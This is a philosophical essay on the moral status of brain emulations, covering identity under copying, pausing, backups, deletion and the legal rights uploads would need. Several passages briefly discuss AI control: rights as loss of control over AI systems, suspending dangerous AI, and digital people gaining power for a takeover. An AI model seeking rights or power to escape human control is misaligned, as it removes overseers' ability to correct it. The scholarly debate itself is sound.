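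Religious versions of the objection appeal to how humans came to exist. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that the American legal tradition reserved rights such as free speech for humans because of beliefs about their created nature. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI similarly describes human grandeur as bestowed on us, with a splendour no machine can replace, according to Today's Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). In a passage quoted in *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, the encyclical also distinguishes people from AI on the ground that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. This second ground would not distinguish an upload from other people if we suppose that she feels both.

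The appeal to creation is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel and Garza are inclined to think that a god who gave unequal status to two psychologically and socially identical beings would be morally deficient. They add that a god who cares enough about human consciousness to give people souls might also give one to the right sort of artificial being. A believer can reply that dignity is a gift, so nobody is wronged by not receiving it, and secular argument probably can't refute this. But uploads, unlike robots, pose a difficulty for the believer unless uploading creates a new person. If uploading preserves the person, as Bostrom and Shulman think it can, the upload is the same person God created. It isn't obvious why she would lose her dignity along with her body, especially since Christians already believe that people outlive their bodies.

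Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, rejects the whole discussion, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. In his view, robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which have mostly increased the power of capital over workers, consumers and voters. The comparison fits a conscious upload badly, because a corporation has no experiences. But his warning that such rights could shield companies from liability does apply, since a firm that ran uploads might blame them for its own decisions. The sensible response would be to keep the firm liable, which is compatible with full moral status for the people it runs.

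### Relationships

Social distance is a poor reason to deny an upload moral status. Many people think they owe most to their family, less to neighbours and fellow citizens, and least to distant strangers, and an artificial being might fall outside all of these groups. But an upload already has family and friends who are close to her. And if no one had duties to outsiders, intelligent aliens who landed here would do no wrong in killing us.

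Mary Anne Warren's view is more careful, and Bostrom and Shulman also list it as a possible exception to the substrate principle. Warren holds that certain psychological capacities are sufficient for moral status, but that relationships can raise the status of beings whose capacities would give them less, such as pets and human babies. A simulated baby with no family might therefore have a lower status than a biological baby with the same mind. An adult upload would not need relationships to raise her status, because she has the capacities herself.

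Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for various reasons, especially to solve practical problems, and not as a property to be discovered. They argue that societies can divide the bundle and give different parts to different beings. This view is helpful for thinking about the rights to make contracts and own property, which societies already grant separately. It is less helpful for thinking about cruelty because, like relational accounts of moral status, it seems to imply that people could avoid wronging an upload simply by granting her no rights.

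Schwitzgebel and Garza's view leaves some room for this objection because it lets moral status depend partly on social relationships. Two people with identical minds could differ in moral status if their relationships differed in the right way, and the upload's family might decide that she is only a recording of someone who died. They allow that other people's opinions of a being's status might be relevant, though they find the idea worrying. It would be safer to hold that relationships can strengthen a person's claims but rejection cannot weaken them.

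### What makers may demand and what they owe

The company that made the upload might say she owes it her existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a fully human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine. When the robot protests, the owner answers that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Some people defend humane meat the same way, arguing that the steer had a good life on the hills and that the rancher would never have bred it except to slaughter it.

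Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether the argument works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the owner with Ana and Vijay, who have a child, raise him happily for eight years, and kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. Ana and Vijay can truthfully say that they would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him. People who create someone with a human mind and expectations of a future take on a responsibility, and they can't later take that person's life as if it were owed to them. The law classes the robot as property, but that doesn't excuse the owner any more than classing people as property excused slaveholders.

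The company has an even weaker case against an upload. The woman had a life and a mind before the company scanned her, so it acted more like a hospital resuscitating a patient than like an inventor. Suppose that before the scan she signed a contract allowing the company to delete her after ten years. If the upload is the same person, she tried to sign away her own future life and may want to change her mind. If the upload is a different person, someone else signed for her. Either way, the signature is a poor justification for deleting her against her will.

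Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and argue that creators owe their creations more than they owe human strangers. They consider three models for the relationship. Employment is usually too weak a model. Parenthood fits a creator who shapes a being that depends on support, though an upload, unlike a child, has mature judgment from the start. A god's relation to its creatures may fit best when someone controls a simulated world and everything in it, including its inhabitants' default level of happiness. Such a person would have something like a god's duty to prevent needless suffering. For an upload, a combination seems best, in which her makers owe her support, as parents do, but have no parental authority over her choices because she is already mature.

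In practice this would mean reliable hardware, tolerable surroundings and a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Bostrom likewise says that creators must make fair provision for those they create, and that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life will probably not be worth living. Bostrom and Shulman extend the duty to whoever starts a particular copy, so a firm that bought the scan data could not leave all these duties to the firm that made the scan. This is consistent with the ontogeny principle, because the upload's origin determines who has special obligations to her but does not raise her moral status.

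Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise against making beings whose moral status is unclear. This advice would count against making the first uploads at all, since nobody could be sure that they were conscious. They add that artificial beings should provoke reactions that match their real status. An upload with her old face and voice would probably attract sympathy whether or not she felt anything, while a conscious upload who could communicate only through text might attract very little.

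### Would an upload pass the test in "The Rights Monster"?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose personhood for current AI systems. Their working paper *The Rights Monster* (November 2026) considers both natural and juristic personhood. In their account, natural persons have inalienable rights because of what they are, while juristic persons have rights because granting them is convenient. Pope Innocent IV drew a similar distinction in 1250, when he wrote that a monastery could have rights, but that these were different in kind from a human's because a monastery has no soul.

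Hoel and Aguirre give consciousness roughly the place that Innocent gave the soul. They hold that natural personhood belongs to rational and intelligent beings, each a unified subject of experience that endures over time and can feel both happiness and suffering. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even if these systems are conscious, their consciousness is not the right kind for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of the leading systems makes the mismatch worse. They do not object to the material itself, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, considers it inappropriate to rule out personhood for an AI merely because it runs on silicon.

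The "monster" of the title comes from juristic personhood. Hoel argues that rights are fundamentally freedom from control and powers to act, so giving them to AI systems means losing control of those systems. AI systems can argue for further rights in a way that companies cannot, and because they are easy to copy, they would soon outnumber human voters if they could vote. Hoel and Aguirre are particularly worried about Delaware, which is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run entirely. The agent would in effect acquire the rights that companies have built up over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

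They recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that courts be able to read and understand AI decisions. They also want developers to adopt "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* defends this as a way to avoid creating conscious beings to serve us and then adjusting their minds until they are happy to do so. *Anima, Bicameral* doubts that the plan is feasible. Removing the parts of a network that resemble a human mechanism of consciousness might not make it unconscious, and would probably make it worse at reasoning. The plan also could not apply to uploads, because a program without the organisation that supports a person's consciousness would no longer emulate her brain.

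A faithful upload would probably pass Hoel and Aguirre's test for natural personhood, although this is an inference from the test as they state it. She reasons as the original woman did, remembers last year, makes plans for next year, and can be happy or miserable. If her consciousness is like the original's, it is also unified. The main doubt is about the hardware. If integrated information theory is right, an ordinary computer would not contain a single subject. But that is a reason to doubt that she is conscious, and we have set that question aside.

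The test should require only that she be able to endure, whether or not anyone lets her. A company could start her each morning, run her for an hour and delete her, or run thousands of short-lived copies at once. She would then look more like the swarms that Hoel and Aguirre have in mind. But it would be perverse if the company could remove her personhood by treating her this way, just as it would be to say that a man with an hour to live is not a person. The worry about votes still applies to uploads, however well they meet the test, because it depends on how easily a mind can be copied.

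### Equal status and equal treatment

If the upload has the same moral status as her neighbour, her headache matters as much as his equally bad headache. Nobody may own her, torture her or experiment on her without her consent, even though she runs on a computer. But people with equal status may still have different claims. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she has more to gain, without thinking that the older patient matters less. Promises and family ties also give us reasons to treat equals differently. For the upload, a recent backup might make an accident less of a loss, and if her emulation ran very fast, a fair prison sentence might have to be measured in the time she experiences.

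Granting an emulated person full moral status would not settle whether the authorities may switch her off. Alexander and Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that if some future AI systems were natural persons under US law, with something like a right to continued existence, courts would still balance that right against other people's right to protection from catastrophic harm. They find that in almost every case relevant to safety, the law would permit a reversible suspension that stored the system's state and was regularly reviewed. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. The same reasoning extends to a dangerous upload, whose suspension would resemble quarantine or detention, but it would not justify a company suspending a harmless upload to save electricity.

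Bostrom and Shulman also allow legal differences for practical reasons. They suggest, for example, that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if each copy had the same moral status as everyone else. Such a rule could easily become an excuse for treating uploads as a lower caste, which the non-discrimination principles are meant to prevent. One safeguard is to ask whether the rule would also apply to a biological person in the same position. A limit on the copies' votes would pass this test, because if a biological woman could produce a thousand adult copies of herself overnight, her country would have to limit their votes too.

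## Copying, pausing and deleting a person

Killing a biological woman irreversibly ends her experience, destroys her body, erases her memories and takes away her future. A right to life protects her against all of these together, so courts have rarely had to ask which of them makes killing wrong. For an upload, these harms can happen separately. Technicians can pause her, which stops her experience but keeps her memories. They can delete her and restore yesterday's backup, in which case she loses a day. They can also run two copies of her and delete one. Sandberg told Live Science that such possibilities confuse many ethical systems. Instead of a single right to life, an upload might need a right to keep running, a right to have her memories kept safe, and a right for each copy of her to continue.

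### Who is Ana?

Suppose a company scans a healthy woman named Ana without harming her brain. (Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes that no machine that could do this is on the horizon.) Ana goes home. The company then starts two copies of her from the scan, in separate virtual flats that at first differ only in the colour of their walls. Call the copies Blue and Green, after their walls, and assume that both are conscious. Both remember Ana's childhood and lying down in the scanner. The three women live separately for a week. Then the company deletes Green, without asking her, to free computer memory.

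Philosophers who ask which of the three is Ana are asking about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two new cars of the same model may be exactly alike, but they are still two cars. Derek Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, remarks that a man may expect to be a different person after his marriage, but that this change would not be his death. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder puzzles about identity than the old thought experiments in which people change bodies.

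On the bodily view, a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, so Ana is the woman who went home. Blue and Green are new people, one week old, who wrongly believe that they had a childhood. The company killed Green but did not harm Ana. Most of Ana's friends would probably see it this way. They might like the view less if the scan had destroyed her brain, because then Ana would have died in the scanner, even if the copies did well.

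On the psychological view, a person continues wherever her memories, beliefs and character continue, provided they have the right kind of cause. If a scan is the right kind of cause, all three women have a good claim to be Ana. They can't all be Ana, because Blue and Green would then be the same person, yet Blue is looking at a blue wall and Green is not. Defenders of the view therefore add a clause that rules out branching (discussed in Parfit 1993). Under this clause, none of the three is Ana. She ceased to exist on the Sunday, though there was no corpse, and Green, a new person, died a week later. It is strange that starting two programs on a server across town should end Ana's existence, when she would have survived if the company had thrown the scan away.

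Closest-continuer theories give a more natural answer. Under these theories, Ana is whoever is most closely related to her earlier self, which is the woman with her body. If the scan had destroyed her body and the company had run only Blue, Blue would have been Ana. But her survival would still depend on who else existed, and Chalmers observes that some people find this unacceptable.

On the branching view, Ana continues along every branch. The three women have an equal claim to her past, but they become distinct as soon as they separate. The philosopher David Lewis showed how this could be consistent by proposing that several people share one body before a split. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley defend branching for uploads and conclude that ending any branch is a death.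 On their view, Green died. Kenneth Hayworth instead thinks identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible if its memories persist. Nobody saved Green's memories of her week, so on his view the company destroyed a week of Ana's life but may not have destroyed a person.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) argues that we have reason to care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and that one person can be psychologically continuous with several successors. Ana is none of the three, but on this view her relation to each of them contains everything important in ordinary survival, so she had no reason to fear the scan. Green is in a worse position. Parfit describes a man on Earth who is about to die of a heart attack while his replica is on Mars. He holds that this man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will live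 for another forty years. By that reasoning, Green has little to regret, because Blue carries on.

Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find such claims hard to believe about himself. Green also remembers a week that Blue does not, which creates a technical difficulty. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation that matters holds between branches as well as along them, and that his argument therefore can't be stated coherently. Parfit had written that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time, so we may not trace it back from Green to Ana and then forward to Blue. This restriction may block the objection, but it also takes away much of Green's consolation, because Blue is then just someone very like her who shares most of her past.

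The theories disagree about whether Green was Ana, but on most of them a conscious woman with plans for the next day ceased to exist when the company deleted Green. If Green had a human mind, the case for equal moral status applies to her either way. Identity matters more for deciding who keeps the house and the marriage than for deciding whether the company did wrong.

### Would a destructive scan kill her?

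Someone deciding whether to have a scan that destroys her brain has strong reason to care whether the copy would be her. Chalmers gives an argument on each side. The argument against survival is that the copy would not be her if her brain were left intact, and it is hard to see how destroying the brain could change that. The argument for survival is that she would plausibly survive having 1% of her brain replaced each month, as in Chalmers's argument about consciousness, and surgeons could make the same replacement in hours, in minutes, and finally all at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one and considers gradual replacement safer.

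*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that it is a mistake to prefer replacing a brain gradually to scanning and copying it. A device that replaces a neuron has to sit beside it, tens of microns away. Over a whole brain, these distances add up to hundreds of kilometres, so moving a mind a few metres across an operating theatre should make no difference. Speed should not matter either, because replacing a brain in 100 days already means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and there is no obvious rate above which the person would die rather than survive.

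This is a good argument against a vague feeling that slower is safer. But it relies heavily on all the procedures producing the same physical brain. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would share his structure without being him. A defender of the bodily view can therefore say that history matters, and that only gradual replacement keeps a brain working throughout.

The answer matters in practice to people involved in biostasis, which preserves people, usually just after legal death, in the hope that future technology will revive them. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 biostasis practitioners to complete a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. One question was whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would revive them and continue their experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 (59%) who mostly or fully expected that it would. Five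 (23%) at least leaned towards no, including four (18%) who mostly or fully expected that it would not. One was unsure.

This is a small group who chose to work in a field that needs some form of revival to succeed. Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In another survey they cite, 40.1% of philosophers considered teletransportation death and 35.2% considered it survival. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic, whereas a doubter's emulation would be distressed to learn what it was. That seems a good reason not to upload anyone who doubts that they would survive.

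### Pausing without end

Pausing an upload is like putting a patient under general anaesthesia. She feels nothing, her memories stay intact, and when the program resumes it seems to her that no time has passed. Chalmers similarly compares reviving a preserved brain to waking from a long coma. Pausing her for one night does her almost no harm. Even a forty-year pause takes no time off her own life, because a stored file does not age, but her daughter may be an old woman by the time she wakes.

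Death is bad, on a common account, because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had. If nobody ever restarts her, she loses that life too, and she never finds out, so storing a harmless woman indefinitely against her will should count as something close to killing her. Unlike a dead person, she could still be restarted. There would be no particular day on which the pause became a killing, and an operator could always claim to be about to restart her. A pause should therefore have an end date or a regular review, like the suspensions that Alexander and Simon think courts would allow for dangerous AI systems.

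### Restoring a backup

Suppose Blue's server burns down on a Tuesday evening and the company restores her from a backup made on Monday night. She remembers nothing of Tuesday. Parfit had a similar but smaller loss when he took a sleeping pill that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half of it. Nobody would say that the pill killed him. The comparison is imperfect, because the same brain woke up the next morning, whereas the fire ended one run of Blue's program and the company began another. But moving an upload to a new machine does that too, and it is hard to believe that routine maintenance would kill her.

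A person restored from an older backup loses more. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel 2026) describes an imaginary case in which an artificial person called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later she is restored from a five-month-old backup and has to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, her friends would have lost much of the person they knew. If it dated from when she was five, the child would probably grow up into someone else. Schwitzgebel suggests that death would become a matter of degree. If searchers then found the original Shriya alive in a tree, there would be two of her, with one branch starting later than the other. *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity* (Yi 2013) discusses such cases.

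Restoration would also complicate promises and crimes. The restored Shriya does not remember agreeing in July to lecture in China. If the first Shriya committed a crime that month, the restored one can argue that she is no guiltier than a copy started in March and living elsewhere would have been. She has a point, but if restoration cancelled guilt, anyone with a recent backup could escape guilt for a crime by being restored from it.

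Backups might also lead other people to treat uploads as expendable. Schwitzgebel thinks firefighters should probably rescue two ordinary humans before two artificial neighbours with seven-month-old backups, but he adds that if irreplaceable humans always come first, the neighbours will not have fully equal rights. Someone who secretly deletes a backup wrongs its owner by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it. In a harder case from Sandberg, an upload volunteers for a painful and lethal experiment because a backup will replace the copy who suffers. The backup prevents most of the loss but not the pain, so whoever feels the pain should be able to stop the experiment, as human research subjects can.

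### Deleting one of two

Now suppose that Blue and Green had walls of the same colour and that their simulations matched in every other way. The programs would run in lockstep, and the women would think the same thoughts. A cautious company might run an upload on two machines like this in case one failed, and it would be surprising if switching off the spare were murder.

Deleting one of two identical emulations might still end an experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of Experience*, argues that two identical brains have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torture would do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe, such a copy very probably does exist. Bostrom also considers splitting every wire and component in a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between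 the halves. The computation continues as before, but he concludes that one stream of experience has become two, because each half could now respond to different inputs without the other.

Even if he is right, deleting one of two identical runs destroys no memory, plan or friendship, and the other woman goes on to think and do everything the deleted one would have. On Parfit's view, nothing important is lost. On the branching view, someone may still lose her own future, and another woman having an identical one does not compensate her. Deletion is easier to defend in this case than in the other three.

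Deleting a copy becomes harder to defend once the runs diverge. By the end of the week, Green has read a novel, quarrelled with a friend and decided to give up teaching, and Blue remembers none of it. If the company had deleted Green after half an hour, the loss would have been about as large as that from Parfit's pill. After ten years, it would be like the death of an adult twin. Cerullo and Wiley's rule that every branch is immediately a distinct person is simple, but it seems to make deletion after half an hour as serious as deletion after ten years. A better rule would treat the loss as growing with time but require consent from the start, because nobody asked Green, whereas Parfit chose to take his pill.

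### What a duplicate life is worth

In *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether it is worth creating the same life more than once. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and some others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are healthy and there is just time to scan them. Programmers can give Alice the same emulated life N times, or give N different people one life each. They can run the lives all at once or one after another. Every life is equally good, no run affects the outside world, and no emulated person knows about the other runs. Kent sees no reason to prefer simultaneous lives to successive ones, but the choice between one person and many is harder. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, and repeating Alice's life is cheaper because it takes only one scan.

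Kent doubts that the values add up in this way, and describes two alternatives:

1. Replication futility: Running Alice's life N times is worth no more than running it once.
2. Replication inferiority: Running her life N times is worth less than running N different lives.

Kent finds it hard to escape the thought that a universe with a billion identical Alices is a worse creation than one with a billion different people. It also seems unfair to give Alice multiple lives and everyone else none. But the usual reason for diminishing value does not apply. People value their eleventh orange less than their first because they tire of oranges, but nobody can tire of Alices, because nobody meets them. The strongest defence of futility is that all the runs amount to a single set of experiences, a view Bostrom rejects. Kent also reads Parfit as inclined towards futility, because Parfit noticed that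 dividing into two people would double the years he had left, yet judged it only about as good as ordinary survival.

If a glitch altered the shade of one pixel in one of Alice's lives, the value of the whole set of lives would hardly change, so what is true of identical lives should be nearly true of very similar ones. Kent sees a danger in this reasoning, because somebody might claim that certain groups of people are all much alike. Kent therefore suggests treating any two existing humans as infinitely different for this purpose, and warns that other measures could become coded attempts to dehumanise people.

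Kent's thought experiment is about which lives to create, so it is risky to draw conclusions from it about which lives people may end. A couple may have good reasons not to have a third child, but those reasons do not allow them to kill one they already have. The second Alice might add little to the value of the universe and still have a claim not to be deleted. Futility also looks much less plausible if Alice's life is agony, since few people would agree that torturing her a second time adds nothing. If Kent's intuition is right about something, it is probably the value of variety, not how much each life matters to the Alice who lives it.

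### Does being copyable lower a person's status?

Someone could use these puzzles to argue that uploads lack full moral status. We treat people as precious partly because nobody can replace them, whereas we buy, sell and discard things we can replace. If a technician can copy an upload as easily as any other file, the upload seems replaceable too, and so more like a thing than a person.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulation would be murder, but deleting one of several copies would at worst be like damaging property. Emulations can be copied perfectly because they consist of digital data, but it may be impossible to copy a biological brain perfectly. The no-cloning theorem of quantum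 mechanics rules out perfect copies of unknown quantum states, and Aaronson explores the conjecture that brains amplify such states enough to affect people's choices. He regards this as an open question and is sceptical of his own proposal.

Suppose the conjecture is false, and a hospital can store a perfect record of Ana's neighbour and rebuild him from it. A burglar strangles him on Tuesday, and the hospital rebuilds him from Monday's record. The burglar has done less harm than an ordinary murderer, and Aaronson's principle explains why. But he has done much more than damage property, because he terrified a man and ended his life against his will. The hospital could also have restored anything destroyed by torturing the man first, so the principle gives hardly any reason against the torture. It also gives too little reason not to kill newborn babies, who have very little knowledge to lose.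 Aaronson sees an advantage in the principle not depending on whether emulations are conscious, but this is also why it leaves out what the victim goes through. Being copyable reduces one of the harms of killing, for the neighbour as much as for an upload, but it doesn't make either of them matter less.

In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, goes further and argues that software can never be conscious, because anyone can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly. Belrose says living things gather experiences and forget them irreversibly, and can't be paused or backed up. The argument is about AI systems, but it also applies to uploads, since they are programs too. Belrose rejects both non-discrimination principles, arguing that history separates real banknotes from counterfeits and that material matters because nobody could build a bridge out of breadsticks. Neither comparison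 weakens the principles much. A banknote's value depends on who issued it, but a headache hurts however the being that has it came to exist. The substrate principle covers only beings that function alike, and a breadstick bridge doesn't function like a real one because it can't carry any weight.

The copyable neighbour is also a problem for Belrose. If he has a headache on Wednesday, it will not stop hurting when the hospital finishes recording him, because nothing in his head has changed. Being able to pause him would make no difference either. McKenzie and colleagues note that researchers have preserved and revived nematode worms. Of the 19 practitioners who gave a date by which preserving and reviving a human patient would have even odds, 15 chose 2100 or earlier. If that happens, nobody will conclude that the patients were never conscious. Belrose could reply that copying is only a symptom,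 and that the real difference is that organisms organise themselves while a program controls a computer. That is a serious reason to doubt that uploads would be conscious, and it is close to Seth's. But it concerns what life contributes to consciousness, and would be just as strong if nobody could copy software.

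## The rights an emulated person would need

An upload depends on whoever controls the machine she runs on. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, points out that anybody with access to the system can erase or alter her mind, and that someone could copy her illegally without her noticing. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, adds that torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. If she has the same moral status as her neighbour, these acts would wrong her, but her status alone will not prevent them. She needs legal rights that fit her situation, and someone to enforce them.

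### Living at someone else's mercy

Chomanski takes a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if and only if:

1. B lacks something that she needs in order to flourish, or that is part of flourishing.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

For an upload, A is the company that hosts her, B is the woman herself, and what she needs is a running computer. Chomanski treats the definition as the extreme case and allows each condition to hold to a greater or lesser degree. She is less vulnerable if several independent hosts would take her, if what the host provides is useful to her but not essential, or if rules limit what the host may do.

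Small children are about this dependent, but they grow up, whereas an upload has an adult's mind and might stay dependent for as long as she exists. Adults sometimes choose to trust other people with their lives, as when they board a plane, but Chomanski objects that nobody can ask an emulation before creating it. The objection applies less clearly to a woman who agreed to her own scan, but it applies fully to a copy that someone starts without asking her.

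Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to create such a dependent person by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar. The embryo would otherwise never develop, and the child will have a good chance of a decent life. But the child will carry an indestructible implant that only Balthasar controls. He can press a button to change the child's personality, intelligence or mood, or to kill the child instantly.

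Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in an ideal world, where everyone always does what justice requires. In a hellish world, where people enjoy making others suffer, accepting would be wrong, and inspectors would not help because they would be just as cruel. In the real world, where most people are mainly self-interested, the answer is unclear. Chomanski concludes that it depends largely on what we can expect people to do with their power, so the main task is to design institutions that make it in their interest to behave well. He thinks the makers of emulations should be regulated, but he rejects a ban because it would give up the benefits and might create a black market.

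The ideal case is complicated by the republican view in political philosophy that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could always change his mind. On that view, a just Balthasar would hand over the controls when the child grew up. Most of the rights an upload needs are likewise ways of transferring control to the upload.

### Consent to the scan

On the bodily view of identity, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person, so nobody should undergo one without consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that governments might also ban attempts to simulate any living person without consent. Consent to a scan would have to cover the procedure, as ordinary medical consent does, and also what others may do with the file, such as how many copies they may start and for what work.

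Such a rule would exclude some people whom others would like to scan. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects the first scans to be of successful volunteers at the peak of their careers, followed soon by destructive scans of the most promising young children. A young child cannot consent, and parents who stood to profit from the copies should not be able to consent for the child. The rule would also exclude some people who might have wanted uploading, such as a man with advanced dementia who never wrote down his wishes.

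A person's consent to being uploaded can't settle everything that happens to the upload later. The upload remembers signing, but the woman who signed didn't know what being an upload is like, as the upload now does. It would be better to treat that consent as permission for a first run, and to ask the upload herself about any further copies.

### Copying and editing

In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", most ems fear mind-theft. A thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy, or learn the original's secrets. In an earlier essay, Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up working under torture in hidden computers. Backups add to the danger because each would be another file to steal, and ems could afford to save one every five minutes of subjective time.

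Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a person's file to kidnapping and human trafficking. Unlike a kidnapping victim, though, a woman whose file is stolen doesn't go missing and may never find out. Copyright law deals with this kind of theft, but remedies such as destroying pirated copies don't fit, because a copied woman is herself a victim and has her own claim to go on living. A ban on all unauthorised copying would be too broad, since hosts have to copy files to back them up or move them. The law should forbid anyone to start or keep a copy of a person for a purpose she has not accepted.

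A right against being edited would correspond to the human right to refuse medical treatment. A patient who regrets an operation can complain afterwards, but an edit could remove the wish to complain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of the person could review the effects and approve or veto the change. This is a good check on technicians, but it would be oppressive if it applied to ordinary changes of mind, because a woman who gradually loses her faith should not need permission from her younger self. Even with edits, the earlier self is not always the better judge, since an addict might veto treatment for her addiction.

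### Privacy of thoughts and memories

An upload's memories are data on a disk that others could read or copy. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what a person knew or intended. A biological suspect can stay silent, but an interrogator could start a copy of an upload, question her, reset her and try again until she gave the answer he wanted. Sandberg calls for strict privacy protection for emulations, which would have to cover questioning copies as well as reading files.

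Privacy also makes cruelty easier to hide. Because a host could torture an upload inside a computer that nobody else may search, Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor even privately owned machines. They propose using digital minds as inspectors. An inspector would have full access, report only whether a crime was being committed, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. The proposal is ingenious, but the inspector should not be an upload, because publishing her code would mean publishing her mind, and she would lose part of her life each time she forgot a visit.

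### Hardware, running time and a way out

Sandberg recommends that emulated people own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, since it is in a sense their body. But an emulated person may share a machine with thousands of others and move to a new one every month, so owning a particular processor might be of little use to her. A secure tenancy would often suit her better. Her host would have to give notice before ending it, and keep her file safe until she found another host. Hosts might respond by turning away poorer tenants, as landlords sometimes do when eviction is difficult.

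Making such rights secure could also help keep relations between states stable. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in processor time, but is more likely to destabilise those relations if processor time is easy to steal.

An emulated person stops running when the electricity does, so her right to life would require somebody to pay to keep her running, whereas a biological person's right to life mostly requires others to leave them alone. Running her more slowly would be cheaper. In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of normal speed she would cost about a thousandth as much. But one of her days would then last nearly three years of clock time, and she could hardly hold a conversation with her daughter. An article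 in Gizmodo on Sandberg's work raises the possibility of a right to live in real time, so that an emulation can take part in non-digital society. If her bills go unpaid, her host might reasonably be allowed to slow her for a while, but not to stop her indefinitely.

An emulated person also needs to be able to leave her host. If the host sends her file to another host but keeps running its own copy, a second woman remains behind. The host would have to pause her, transfer the file and erase its copy, and she would have to trust that it had not hidden another.

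MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Without the ban, a host could override an emulated person's refusal by restoring her from a backup made before she refused. If she asks on Friday never to run again, but her backup from the previous Monday contains no such wish, it seems best to follow her latest instructions, as doctors usually do, after waiting long enough to rule out temporary despair. The right would also need an exception for lawful detention, or an upload could escape a prison sentence by asking to move to another server.

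### Property, contracts and lawsuits

MacAskill and Moorhouse would first consider negative rights, which require others not to interfere. Their examples are the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for injuries. Writing about digital people in general, they argue mainly that these rights could prevent massive harms and would give digital people attractive alternatives to violence, deception and coercion. But they do not want to grant as many rights as possible, because some would make a gradual or sudden takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a similar tension between guarding against dangerous AI systems and treating AI systems well.

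Starting with these rights is sensible, but it doesn't avoid the worry about power. A group of fast-working copies that saved most of its income could buy companies, newspapers and land without casting a vote. A single upload gives little cause for this worry, because she has human motives and no more power than a neighbour with the same savings. The danger comes from large numbers of copies and high speeds, so it would be fairer to regulate those than to deny every upload a bank account.

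Copying complicates property and contracts. In an example from Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer lets someone pay to copy her. The original keeps her painting, spouse and job, while the copy starts from scratch. This is a good default when the lawyer chose to be copied, because the copy remembers accepting the terms. If a company copied her without permission, it should have to pay for the copy's new start. Contracts would also have to specify which copies they bind, or a debtor could copy herself and argue that the other copy owes the money.

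A right to sue is little use without evidence. The law could require hosts to keep tamper-proof records of every time they start, pause, copy or edit an emulated person, and courts could presume against the host when records are missing.

### Work by the hour

*The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of working life among emulations. Hanson assumes that emulations become cheap while other AI is still less than halfway to human abilities, and he applies standard economics to a world with little regulation. Trained AI systems have advanced so much faster than emulation that this order now looks unlikely. If those systems did most of the work, emulations might struggle to find jobs. The book is still useful for showing what competition would do to people who can be copied.

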